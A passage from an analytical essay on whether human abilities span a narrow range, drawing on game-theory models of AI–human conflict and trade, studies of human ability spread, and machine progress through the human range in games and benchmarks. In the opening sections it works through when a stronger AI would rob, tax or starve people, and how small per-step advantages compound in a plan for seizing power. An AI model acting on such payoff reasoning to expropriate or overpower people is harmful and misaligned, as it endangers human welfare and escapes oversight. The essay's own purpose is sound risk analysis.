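Another of their examples can be used to quantify the gap. Two sides dispute a stock of resources, a war would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the stock to each side, so both would prefer to divide it peacefully. If the AI side instead wins with probability p, war is worth 0.8p of the stock to it, and it will accept an equal division only if p is below 0.625. Under Tullock's formula, p reaches 0.625 when the AI side is 1.67 times as strong as humanity at m = 1, 1.14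 times at m = 4, and 7.7 times at m = 0.25.

Peace can survive a much larger gap if the division is unequal. If the AI side is a hundred times as strong and m = 1, war is worth 79% of the stock to it and less than 1% to humans. Any peaceful division that leaves humans with between 1% and 21% is better for both sides than fighting. But if the AI side learns to win while destroying only 1% of the stock, humans can keep at most about 2%. A large gap therefore worsens the terms for humans, and the ability to win with little damage removes most of the divisions that both sides would prefer to war.

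Trade could improve these terms, even if AI systems become better than people at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do them. The accountant has a comparative advantage in doing taxes, which means the accountant gives up less by doing them than the lawyer would.

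Whether people would have such an advantage depends on what AI systems are short of. If they are short of chips, they may benefit from hiring people for work that would otherwise use computing time, since people don't need AI chips to live. If they are short of energy, people compete with them for it, and a system that does every job with less energy than people need would gain more by taking the power supply and letting people starve. A more capable system might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, so greater capability does not always make people less useful to it.

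The gap may also grow while the two sides trade. Salib and Goldstein admit that a system could use its earnings to become strong enough that it no longer needs humans. They suggest banning AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and giving humans ways to make an attack less worthwhile for the AI, such as a mechanism that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency.

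### A superintelligence that wants zinc

Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) starts with people who can punish an AI system, then weakens their position step by step. The system gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own.

If people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by being robbed, the system buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere, so people can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The local system can either take everything now or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

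Let S be what the system gets in the period when it takes everything, s its income in each later period, and T what it gets from skimming in every period. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. The system's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain in the next period is worth to it now. It skims if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Thompson gives no numbers, but if S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the system skims when δ is at least 0.5.

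In the third version, people cannot leave. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce much afterwards. A patient system therefore taxes them but leaves them enough to make further work worthwhile. The economist Mancur Olson called this kind of stake in the subjects' output an "encompassing interest" and used it to explain why a secure autocrat may plunder less than a passing bandit.

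Finally, Thompson considers a system that gets only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. To get more zinc, the system must pay in advance, and people deliver it later. The system pays if the discounted value of the trade exceeds what it could get by ignoring people.

A gap defeats each arrangement in a different way:

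| What protects people | What the system does | When the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Buys zinc | Punishing the system costs more than the theft |
| Flight to a rival | Skims | One system outgrows its rivals, or they collude |
| An encompassing interest | Taxes | The system earns as much without human work as it would from taxes |
| Trade on credit | Pays in advance | Ignoring people pays as well as trading with them |

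Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

But his inequality can also fail if the system's income after robbing people rises, for example because it builds robots that mine zinc. In the example above, if s rises from 2 to 5, the patience required rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If s reaches 6, the same as the income from taxing people, no degree of patience below 1 is enough. The relevant gap is therefore between what the system can produce without people and what it can get from them. A system vastly more intelligent than anyone alive could still choose to tax people because it had no robots, while a less intelligent one with good robots might rob them.

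Thompson would reply that, because of comparative advantage, even a system that was better than people at mining might leave the mining to them and spend its computing power on harder problems. This reply has the same limits as in Salib and Goldstein's game, since people also use energy and land that the system may want. Even a community that produces only enough to live on, and so has no surplus to steal, occupies land. Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient system that harms people as a side effect, and suggests that people might pay it to stop, though they could do so only if they had something it wanted.

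An AI system's patience does not always protect people either. A patient system might spend twenty years building machines to replace its human miners, while an impatient one might not make that investment.

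## Measurements of how far human abilities spread

The second premise of the narrow-range argument is that human abilities lie close together. Researchers have reported ratios between strong and weak performers from less than 2 to more than 50. The ratios differ mainly because the researchers measured different things.

### Why IQ gives no answer

IQ scores cannot give a meaningful ratio between people's abilities because the scale has no true zero. *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*, part of a Macmillan psychology textbook, explains that the average is arbitrarily set at 100 and that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

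On this scale, about two people in a thousand score below 57 and two in a thousand score above 143. The ratio of these two scores is 2.5. If the inventors of the scale had set the average at 1,000 and kept the same spacing, those two scores would become 957 and 1,043, and the ratio would fall to 1.09 without any change in people's abilities.

IQ is even less useful for comparing people with other kinds of mind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go with a wider set of abilities. But this is at best a correlation within one species, so the same score from a machine does not show that it has those abilities.

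### Wechsler's ratios

Before David Wechsler designed some of the world's most widely used intelligence tests, he was interested in measures that, unlike IQ, have a true zero. Wechsler (1935) complained in *The Range of Human Capacities* that investigators were so intent on showing how much people differ that they had hardly considered whether psychology might have natural constants, as astronomy does. He hoped to find some in the limits of human variation.

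William Stephenson, in a 1936 review of the book, described the method. Wechsler gathered about ninety sets of measurements, each covering between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For each trait he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the larger figure by the smaller. He left out the 1st and the 1,000th because extreme values are the most likely to be errors or freaks. These are some of the ratios:

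| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning test | 3.81 |

Stephenson was struck by how small the ratios were, but he noticed that they grew with the complexity of the task. He also suspected Wechsler of looking for perfection in his numbers. Wechsler had once proposed that the greatest difference between people was a ratio of 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. In the book, he found that his ratios clustered around powers of 1.26.

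Many of the traits he chose are ones the body has to hold steady, which made small ratios likely. Nobody's temperature is twice anyone else's, because a person couldn't survive being that hot, but this is no guide to how much people differ at planning a campaign.

Some of the ratios also depend on an arbitrary zero, as ratios of IQ scores do. Two people with temperatures of 36 and 37.4 degrees Celsius differ by a ratio of 1.04, but in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the ratio is less than 1.005. Ratios of heights in metres can mislead too, because a jumper's centre of gravity starts about a metre above the ground. Clearing a bar at two metres takes about a metre of lift, which is many times the lift needed to clear a bar at one metre, although the bar is only twice as high.

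Stephenson's main objection was about units. Each year about 400 students took an intelligence test for entrance to University College London, and their scores ranged from 50 to 400, a ratio of 8. The test was timed, and slow students rarely finished a question before they had to move on. Stephenson thought a longer test with more questions would widen the difference, and that testing a wide enough range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds.

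Wechsler's cut at one in a thousand also leaves out about eight million people now alive at the top of any given ability, including nearly everyone who is commonly thought of as a genius. The same cut leaves out much of the variation in height. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, puts the common range of human height at a factor of about 1.5 and the full range at about 4.

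The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects instead to Wechsler's use of "capacity" to mean what a person can do now. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, he argues that the word properly means the most that something could hold. A car boot's capacity is the number of suitcases it can hold, not the number in it today. Measurements of present ability reflect both talent and practice. A reading test a thousand years ago would have shown a vast gap between monks and ploughmen, most of which schools have since closed. Present ability is still the right thing to measure for the narrow-range argument, because people cannot use undeveloped potential to subdue their neighbours.

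Wechsler's ratios of 2 or 3 are therefore reasonable evidence about bodies and simple tasks, and weak evidence about anything harder.

### What people produce

According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought that a genius differs very little in capacity from a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in output.

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley counted scientists' publications and found that some scientists produced new work at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or talk. Shockley later promoted eugenics, and *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about the paper, traces the roots of those views to it. However, a count of publications cannot show whether the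 differences are inborn.

Ordinary jobs show a smaller spread. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, looked at the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of average output. In a job where this figure is 19%, a worker one standard deviation above average produces 19% more than the average worker. They found that the figure was higher in jobs that require people to process more information.

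We can convert their figures into Wechsler's ratio if we assume that output follows a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. An ordinary bell curve cannot be right for the most complex jobs, because it would give nearly 2% of workers a negative output.

| Complexity of job (excluding sales) | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Approximate ratio of the 999th worker to the 2nd |
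|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 3 |
| Medium | 32% | 6 |
| High | 48% | 14 |

The simplest jobs give about the same ratio as Wechsler's simple tasks, and complex jobs give a much larger one. Sales jobs, which the table leaves out, showed still more variation. Schmidt (1998) points out that employers turn away many weak applicants, so people already in a job differ less from one another than everyone who might have done it. Hunter and colleagues had adjusted their figures to allow for this.

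### How small advantages multiply

Shockley inferred from the shape of his data that a scientist's productivity is the product of several nearly independent factors. If he was right, the small ratios for simple skills and the large ratios for output can both be correct.

Suppose a research project leads to a published paper only if the researcher gets through five steps: choosing a good problem, solving it, seeing why the result matters, writing it up and getting it past the referees. A strong researcher succeeds at each step 80% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, a ratio of 2, which is well within Wechsler's range. The strong researcher then publishes from 33% of projects (0.8⁵) and the weak one from 1% (0.4⁵), so their outputs differ by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. A sixth step would raise the ratio to 64, past Shockley's figure of fifty.

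Suppose half of all researchers are strong at each step, and being strong at one step doesn't make a researcher more likely to be strong at another.

| Steps at which the researcher is strong | Share of researchers | Papers per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 in 32 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 in 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 in 32 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 in 32 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 1 |

Output is lopsided even though the skills are spread evenly around the middle. The top 19% of researchers, those strong at four or five steps, write 46% of the papers. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on such processes, notes that variables multiplied together in this way tend to give a log-normal curve, and uses a series of steps, each with a threshold to pass, as an example.

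Zener (1968) developed a way to infer the number of factors behind a productivity curve. He assumed that each factor is spread uniformly from zero to some maximum. A researcher with a single factor near zero then produces very little, however high the others are, which may be why more than a third of the staff in the data he discussed had produced nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to a plan for seizing power if the plan has many steps and all of them have to work. An agent twice as likely as a person to succeed at each of ten steps would be about a thousand times as likely to complete the plan. Small advantages can multiply into such a large one only if the steps are hard for people. If people already succeed at each step 90% of the time, they complete all ten 35% of the time, so even a perfect agent would be less than three times as likely to complete the plan.

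### Heavy tails

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested the common assumption in management research that performance follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For each sample, they compared the fit of a bell curve with that of a power law, a heavy-tailed curve in which extreme performers are much more common.

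One study counted the articles that researchers published in the five leading journals of each of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. A bell curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 authors in agriculture would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Of 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy, it predicts that 5 would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did. It also predicts that at most 13 members of the US House of Representatives would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 had. A power law fitted the data better than a bell curve in all 54 academic fields and all 42 samples of entertainers, but in only 31 of the 42 samples of politicians.

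Another distribution could easily fit these data better than a bell curve, because nobody can have fewer than zero publications and the data left out researchers who had none in these journals. The agriculture authors averaged 1.91 articles each with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a bell curve would give a large share of them a negative number of articles.

In 2017, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley ran a harder test in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, comparing seven kinds of curve across 229 samples. An exponential tail, which falls away faster than a power law, was likely the best fit for 75% of them. The difference is large at the top. Under one power law the paper uses as an illustration, the best 10% of performers account for 99.5% of all output. With an exponential tail, output is still lopsided, but performers far above everyone else are rarer than the 2012 paper suggested.

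Joo and colleagues also suggest that the log-normal curve could come from a feedback loop, in which past success makes each later success larger, and the exponential tail from people who steadily add to their output at different rates. Their result therefore counts against feedback as the usual explanation. It is compatible with Shockley's idea, because a product of several skills could make one person's steady rate much higher than another's.

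Output is still an unreliable measure of capability. Scientists with large laboratories put their names on more papers. The number of Grammy nominations is limited, so a singer who is slightly better than her rivals every year could receive most of them. In Tullock's terms, this is a contest with a high value of m.

### Room below and room above

AI Impacts uses evidence of this kind to argue that the human range is wide compared with the distance from no ability to a mediocre human. For science, it takes a lower figure than fifty from Shockley's paper: the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive and most numerous ones. If mediocre output counts as 1 and excellent output as 10, output rises by 1 from nothing to mediocre and by 9 from mediocre to excellent.

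AI Impacts adds that for most tasks, human performance goes down to zero. Some people in comas can do almost nothing, and people with varying degrees of impairment fall between them and the champions. In one year of the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners take. AI Impacts also points out that in several board games, machines took decades to progress from the level of weak human players to that of excellent ones.

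Some of these examples are less informative than they look. Mathematicians write the Putnam problems to separate the excellent from the very good, so many contestants can be expected to score zero. On any task chosen from the edge of what people can do, the average person will seem to have almost no ability. AI Impacts is unsure how common such large ratios are, and whether they come from general cognitive ability or from training and other skills.

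AI Impacts also says that it does not consider how far ability could extend above the human level, which is the most important question for the narrow-range argument. Knowing that one runner is four times as fast as another does not help anyone estimate the speed of a motorcycle. The range of human ability could cover most of the distance from zero to the best human and still be a very small part of the distance from zero to the best possible machine.

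### Broken parts

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that it is a mistake to infer a narrow range of human ability from the similarity of human brains. Some people reason that if the dullest and sharpest people have nearly identical brains, very little design work separates them, and an AI system that matched the dullest would soon pass the sharpest.

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A mechanic can fix a slow one in an afternoon, because it just has a broken fuel tank and nearly all the design work is already done. Someone who has just built a first car that goes two miles an hour has two centuries of work ahead. The smartest people may likewise be better-made copies of the same design as everyone else. Grace also points out that a dead brain can closely resemble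 a living one, and that AI systems surpassed the abilities of a dead brain long ago without quickly surpassing those of living people.

Harmful mutations are one way the copies could differ. Every child is born with some new mutations, a few of them harmful. Natural selection removes the harmful ones slowly, and new ones keep arising. In the simplest model, if a harmful variant arises with probability u in each generation and reduces its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction s, its frequency settles at about u/s. With u at one in 100,000 and s at one in 1,000, about 1% of gene copies carry it. Thousands of genes affect the brain, so everyone inherits some damage, some people more than others.

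The value of u/s does not depend on how hard it would be for an engineer, or for evolution, to improve on an undamaged brain, so people would differ in ability whether the next improvement was easy or almost impossible. Grace concludes that the spread of human ability is weak evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence. She allows that it would be stronger evidence if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to how hard it is to make a small improvement in design, or if researchers learned that most of the variation comes from something other than harmful mutations.

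A reader of Grace's post asked whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better copies of an existing design. Grace answered that it would be strange for engineers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Her answer was reasonable in 2015, but it applies less well to neural networks, because developers have often got much better results from a familiar design by training a larger version on more data.

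The argument from mutations weakens a claim about the speed of AI progress but, if anything, slightly supports the possibility of machines far more able than people. If harmful mutations slightly impair everyone alive, a person with none might be more able than anyone who has ever lived, without any change to the basic human design.

### The distance to the chimpanzee

Another way to judge whether the human range is narrow is to compare it with the distance between humans and their closest relatives, as Yudkowsky did in his drawing.

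The physical difference between human and chimpanzee brains is modest. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, and she has estimated about 28 billion for the chimpanzee. Both ratios are about 3, no larger than some of Wechsler's ratios between one person and another.

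But grams and neurons are poor measures of ability. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average man's. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. A threefold difference in brain tissue might correspond to a small difference in ability or an enormous one.

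Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a useful tool. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of these right. Other tests were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following someone's gaze. The children got about 74% of those right and the chimpanzees about 36%.

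The comparison is not entirely fair to either species. The testers were human, which may have helped the children in the social tests. But many of the chimpanzees were adolescents or adults, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The result does show that humans start life with an advantage in learning from others, but not in every kind of thinking.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mainly to culture accumulated over many generations, and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had run out of supplies and were eating nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha people did to make it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took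 him in. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know the preparation method, which no single person had invented.

If Henrich is right, humans' power over chimpanzees is poor evidence of what a more intelligent individual could do. A lone human raised without language or tools would be no great threat to a troop of chimpanzees. Humans can defeat chimpanzees because they belong to societies that produce rifles, which no single member could make from scratch.

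A defender of the narrow-range argument can reply that chimpanzees have also had millions of years to accumulate a culture, and have got no further than cracking nuts with stones. Some difference between human and chimpanzee brains must explain why only humans built on what earlier generations knew. A small difference may have crossed a threshold, in which case the size of a capability gap is an unreliable guide to the power that results. The cultural explanation also offers little comfort about AI systems, because they can learn from most of what people have written down, and developers can copy what one system has learned into another without years of teaching.

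### More than one line

Comparisons between species also depend on the choice of task, so a result on one task doesn't place one species above another in general. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu became famous in 2007 for remembering the positions of numerals that flashed on a screen for about a fifth of a second, which he did better than university students. Other researchers later found that people could match him after enough practice.

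A single score comparing people and machines would require arbitrary choices, which Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel describe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Someone would have to divide thinking into types of task and decide how much each type counts. Suppose a machine scores 10 at arithmetic and 2 at persuasion, and a person scores 4 and 6. If both tasks count equally, the machine wins by an average of 6 to 5. If persuasion counts double, the person wins by 5.3 to 4.7. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to choose between such weightings. They also ask why human strengths should set the standard, when people learn language easily but reason badly about abstract propositions and cannot hold much in mind at once.

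A single score works better among people than this suggests, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. That pattern may not hold for machines, so a ranking that is useful for people may not extend to them.

The objection matters less if the question is about domination rather than intelligence in general. The relevant tasks are then those that help one agent subdue others, such as planning, deception, winning allies and inventing weapons. None of the studies of human spread measured ability at these tasks directly. The closest measure is the number of terms served in the House of Representatives, but sitting members have advantages in fundraising and name recognition that would keep many of them in office even if their challengers were just as able.

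## How machines have passed through the human range

Machine progress offers a way to measure how wide the human range is relative to the levels of ability above and below it, which comparing people with one another cannot show. In several games, machines started at or below the level of human beginners, overtook the champions and kept improving. If the human range were narrow, a machine that improved at a steady pace would pass through it quickly.

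### Decades between beginner and champion

Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the human range in Elo ratings, from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest rating a human has reached (Magnus Carlsen in 2014). The first complete chess program dates from about 1957 and may already have played at 800. The program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, so machines took about 49 years to cross the range. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one short match doesn't show that it was the better player overall. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from an unsourced diagram, but even with a starting date of 1970, the crossing would have taken 36 years.

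Programs took more than 30 years to pass through the human range in Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. A newer version then won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. Grace reasoned that if the older version could beat Ke in more than 11% of games, the newer one would beat him more than half the time.

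In the video game StarCraft, AI took about 20 years to cross most of the human range, without reaching the level of the best players. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates this progress from 1998, when the game came out, to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. He warns that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it is limited to giving commands at human speed. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019) reports that a later version ranked above 99.8% of players.

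Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without training tried the task and had a median score of 81%. The expert benchmark was a person who practised on hundreds of images and then scored 94.9%. Programs passed the untrained people in 2012 and the expert in 2015.

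| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, about 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Limit hold'em poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

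The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which also dates when programs crossed the human range on ImageNet. The ImageNet dates depend heavily on definitions. The paper treats an error rate of 5.1% as average human performance, while AI Impacts treats the same rate as expert performance. The paper also counts a program as superhuman only when it makes half as many errors, which moves the end of the crossing to 2017.

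"Untrained" also means different things in different tasks. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess is a novice, but everyone who tried ImageNet had been recognising objects since infancy, and practice mostly taught them to distinguish things like dog breeds. Programs needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained level on this task, so the long period of improvement came before they entered the human range. In chess and StarCraft, the first programs started at about beginner level, and programs then spent decades within the human range.

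### Einstein and the mouse

These histories fit poorly with Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He had once found the drawing convincing, and progress in Go had seemed to confirm it. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. As far as he knew, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. But Grace's longer record showed that Go programs had been improving fairly gradually for decades before that leap.

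Grace attributed the spread of human ability to harmful mutations, but Alexander thought this left too much unexplained. Mutations may explain why people differ, but a mouse still seems much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein.

Alexander then suggested that human brains are badly adapted to chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her expensive computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds an extremely slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Weak chess players may be using their brains in this roundabout way, while masters, who describe seeing patterns on the board, may have found a more direct way. The human range would then be wide in chess and narrow in anything people evolved to do. ImageNet fits this idea well. He gave driving as a counter-example, since it also relies on recognising objects and moving among them.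 Self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

Another possibility is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that their overall performance falls within the human range. Alexander found it suspicious that the average landed there so often. One of his readers answered that people only hold contests when both sides have a chance of winning. Lists of crossing times therefore leave out arithmetic, where machines surpassed everyone almost at once, and this makes slow crossings look more typical than they are.

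Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range really is enormous. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A program that started from zero and gained 4 points a year would match the chimpanzee after 5 years and need another 45 to reach Einstein. He thought this fitted the data, though he could hardly believe it. If so, machines would also progress slowly through the human range in science and politics. But evolution would have raised intelligence greatly in a short time, so more of the same ingredients might take a machine much further.

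The invented numbers make the explanation circular, and real measurements do not settle the spacing. Alexander mentions the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The ratios support Yudkowsky, because the chimpanzee's quotient is five times the mouse's while the human's is three times the chimpanzee's. The differences support his critics, because the quotient rises by 2 from mouse to chimpanzee and by 5 from chimpanzee to human.

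### Months instead of decades

Recent general-purpose models have moved through some tests much faster than chess programs moved through the human range. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set that September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and the earlier model would have been marked correct on every faulty problem without them, the corrections would explain less than half of the rise.

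ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

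That figure depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a second harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an older model. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is the fairer measure of progress because it excludes the gain from switching harnesses.

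Neither FrontierMath Tier 4 nor ARC-AGI-3 shows how long machines took to pass through the human range, which AI Impacts measured for chess. Almost anyone who tried FrontierMath Tier 4 would score zero, so a model that scored 5% may already have been above nearly everyone. ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people who have never seen the games, so a perfect score means the machine has matched a competent newcomer, and the test has no expert standard equivalent to a chess grandmaster.

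A fast crossing also does not prove that the human range is narrow, because speed depends on effort and computing power. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) estimates that doubling a chess program's hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points. If computing power doubled every two years, the 49 years of the chess crossing contained about 25 doublings, worth roughly 750 to 1,500 of the 2,082 points between a beginner and Carlsen. The rest had to come from better algorithms. A more recent comparison of chess engines, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes 30–50% of their progress to computing power. If hardware had doubled every six months, the same 25 doublings would have taken about 12 years, but the human range in chess would have been just as wide.

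Grace expected general AI to take some time to progress from the level of the least able workers to that of AI researchers, since narrow programs had crossed the human range slowly. She thought this could be wrong if machines came to think more like people, because they might then gain more from extra hardware than chess programs had. She very roughly estimated that human brains gain 300 points for each doubling in size, though she called the correlations behind this estimate problematic.

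A test with a maximum score cannot show how far a machine has surpassed people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% and used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players. The score was almost at its maximum, but the action count still showed a large difference. Mistakes in the answer key can make the problem worse. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a program that named every object correctly would still lose marks.

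### How far above the best player

Elo ratings have no top score. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the expected score of the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The Elo formula is the same as Tullock's contest formula with m = 1, if every 400 points multiply a player's strength by ten. It is also the same as Hirshleifer's difference formula, with ratings in place of strengths. Like IQ points, Elo points have no true zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful.

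The best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 3,558 in July 2020, 676 points above Carlsen's peak. Taken at face value, that lead is about a third of the distance between the best human and a beginner, and it would give Carlsen an expected score of about 2% against the program.

But the two ratings are not on the same scale. A rating summarises results against a particular group of opponents, and chess programs now earn theirs almost entirely against other programs. Adding 200 points to the rating of every program on the list would not change the expected results among them. Different groups of human players also produce different scales. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman converts one series of games into ratings of 2,582 for official blitz chess, 2,860 on the website Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com.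 More games between people and programs would help only a little in connecting their scales, because it takes hundreds of games to tell an expected score of 1% from one of 2%.

Ratings also don't show how far performance can rise above the best humans before it reaches a limit. AI Impacts knew of no upper bound for chess, but chess is a finite game, so perfect play exists in principle. Even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who made no serious mistakes. If the best programs already play close to perfectly, further improvement will earn them few extra points.

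### Playing with a piece missing

Handicap games are another way to measure a player's lead. The stronger player starts without a piece, and the handicap that makes the contest even shows how much material the extra skill is worth. These games also test how far skill can make up for having fewer resources, which is relevant to AI because a new system would probably be short of them.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. Volunteers have adapted it to play without a knight, a rook or the queen, and Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers. The results below come from three Leela Chess Zero sources, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), as well as Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs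 Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Times are for each player, with the seconds added after every move. The named opponents are all grandmasters, the highest rank in chess.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 3–7 |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 sec | 15–3 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Fast, partly 3 min + 2 sec | 9.5–4.5 |
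| A knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 sec | 3.5–4.5 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 sec | 8.5–0.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 min + 2 sec | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 17 players with ratings from 1,900 to 2,463 | 90 min + 30 sec | 22–9 |
| The queen | Players above 3,000 on Lichess's one-minute scale | 1 min | 363–83 |
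| The queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 min + 1 sec | 14–20 |

Caruana and Nakamura were among the best chess players in the world, but neither could match the chess engine Leela in fast games, even with an extra knight. Nakamura did better with an extra rook but still lost, and he drew a match of very fast games in which Leela played without a queen.

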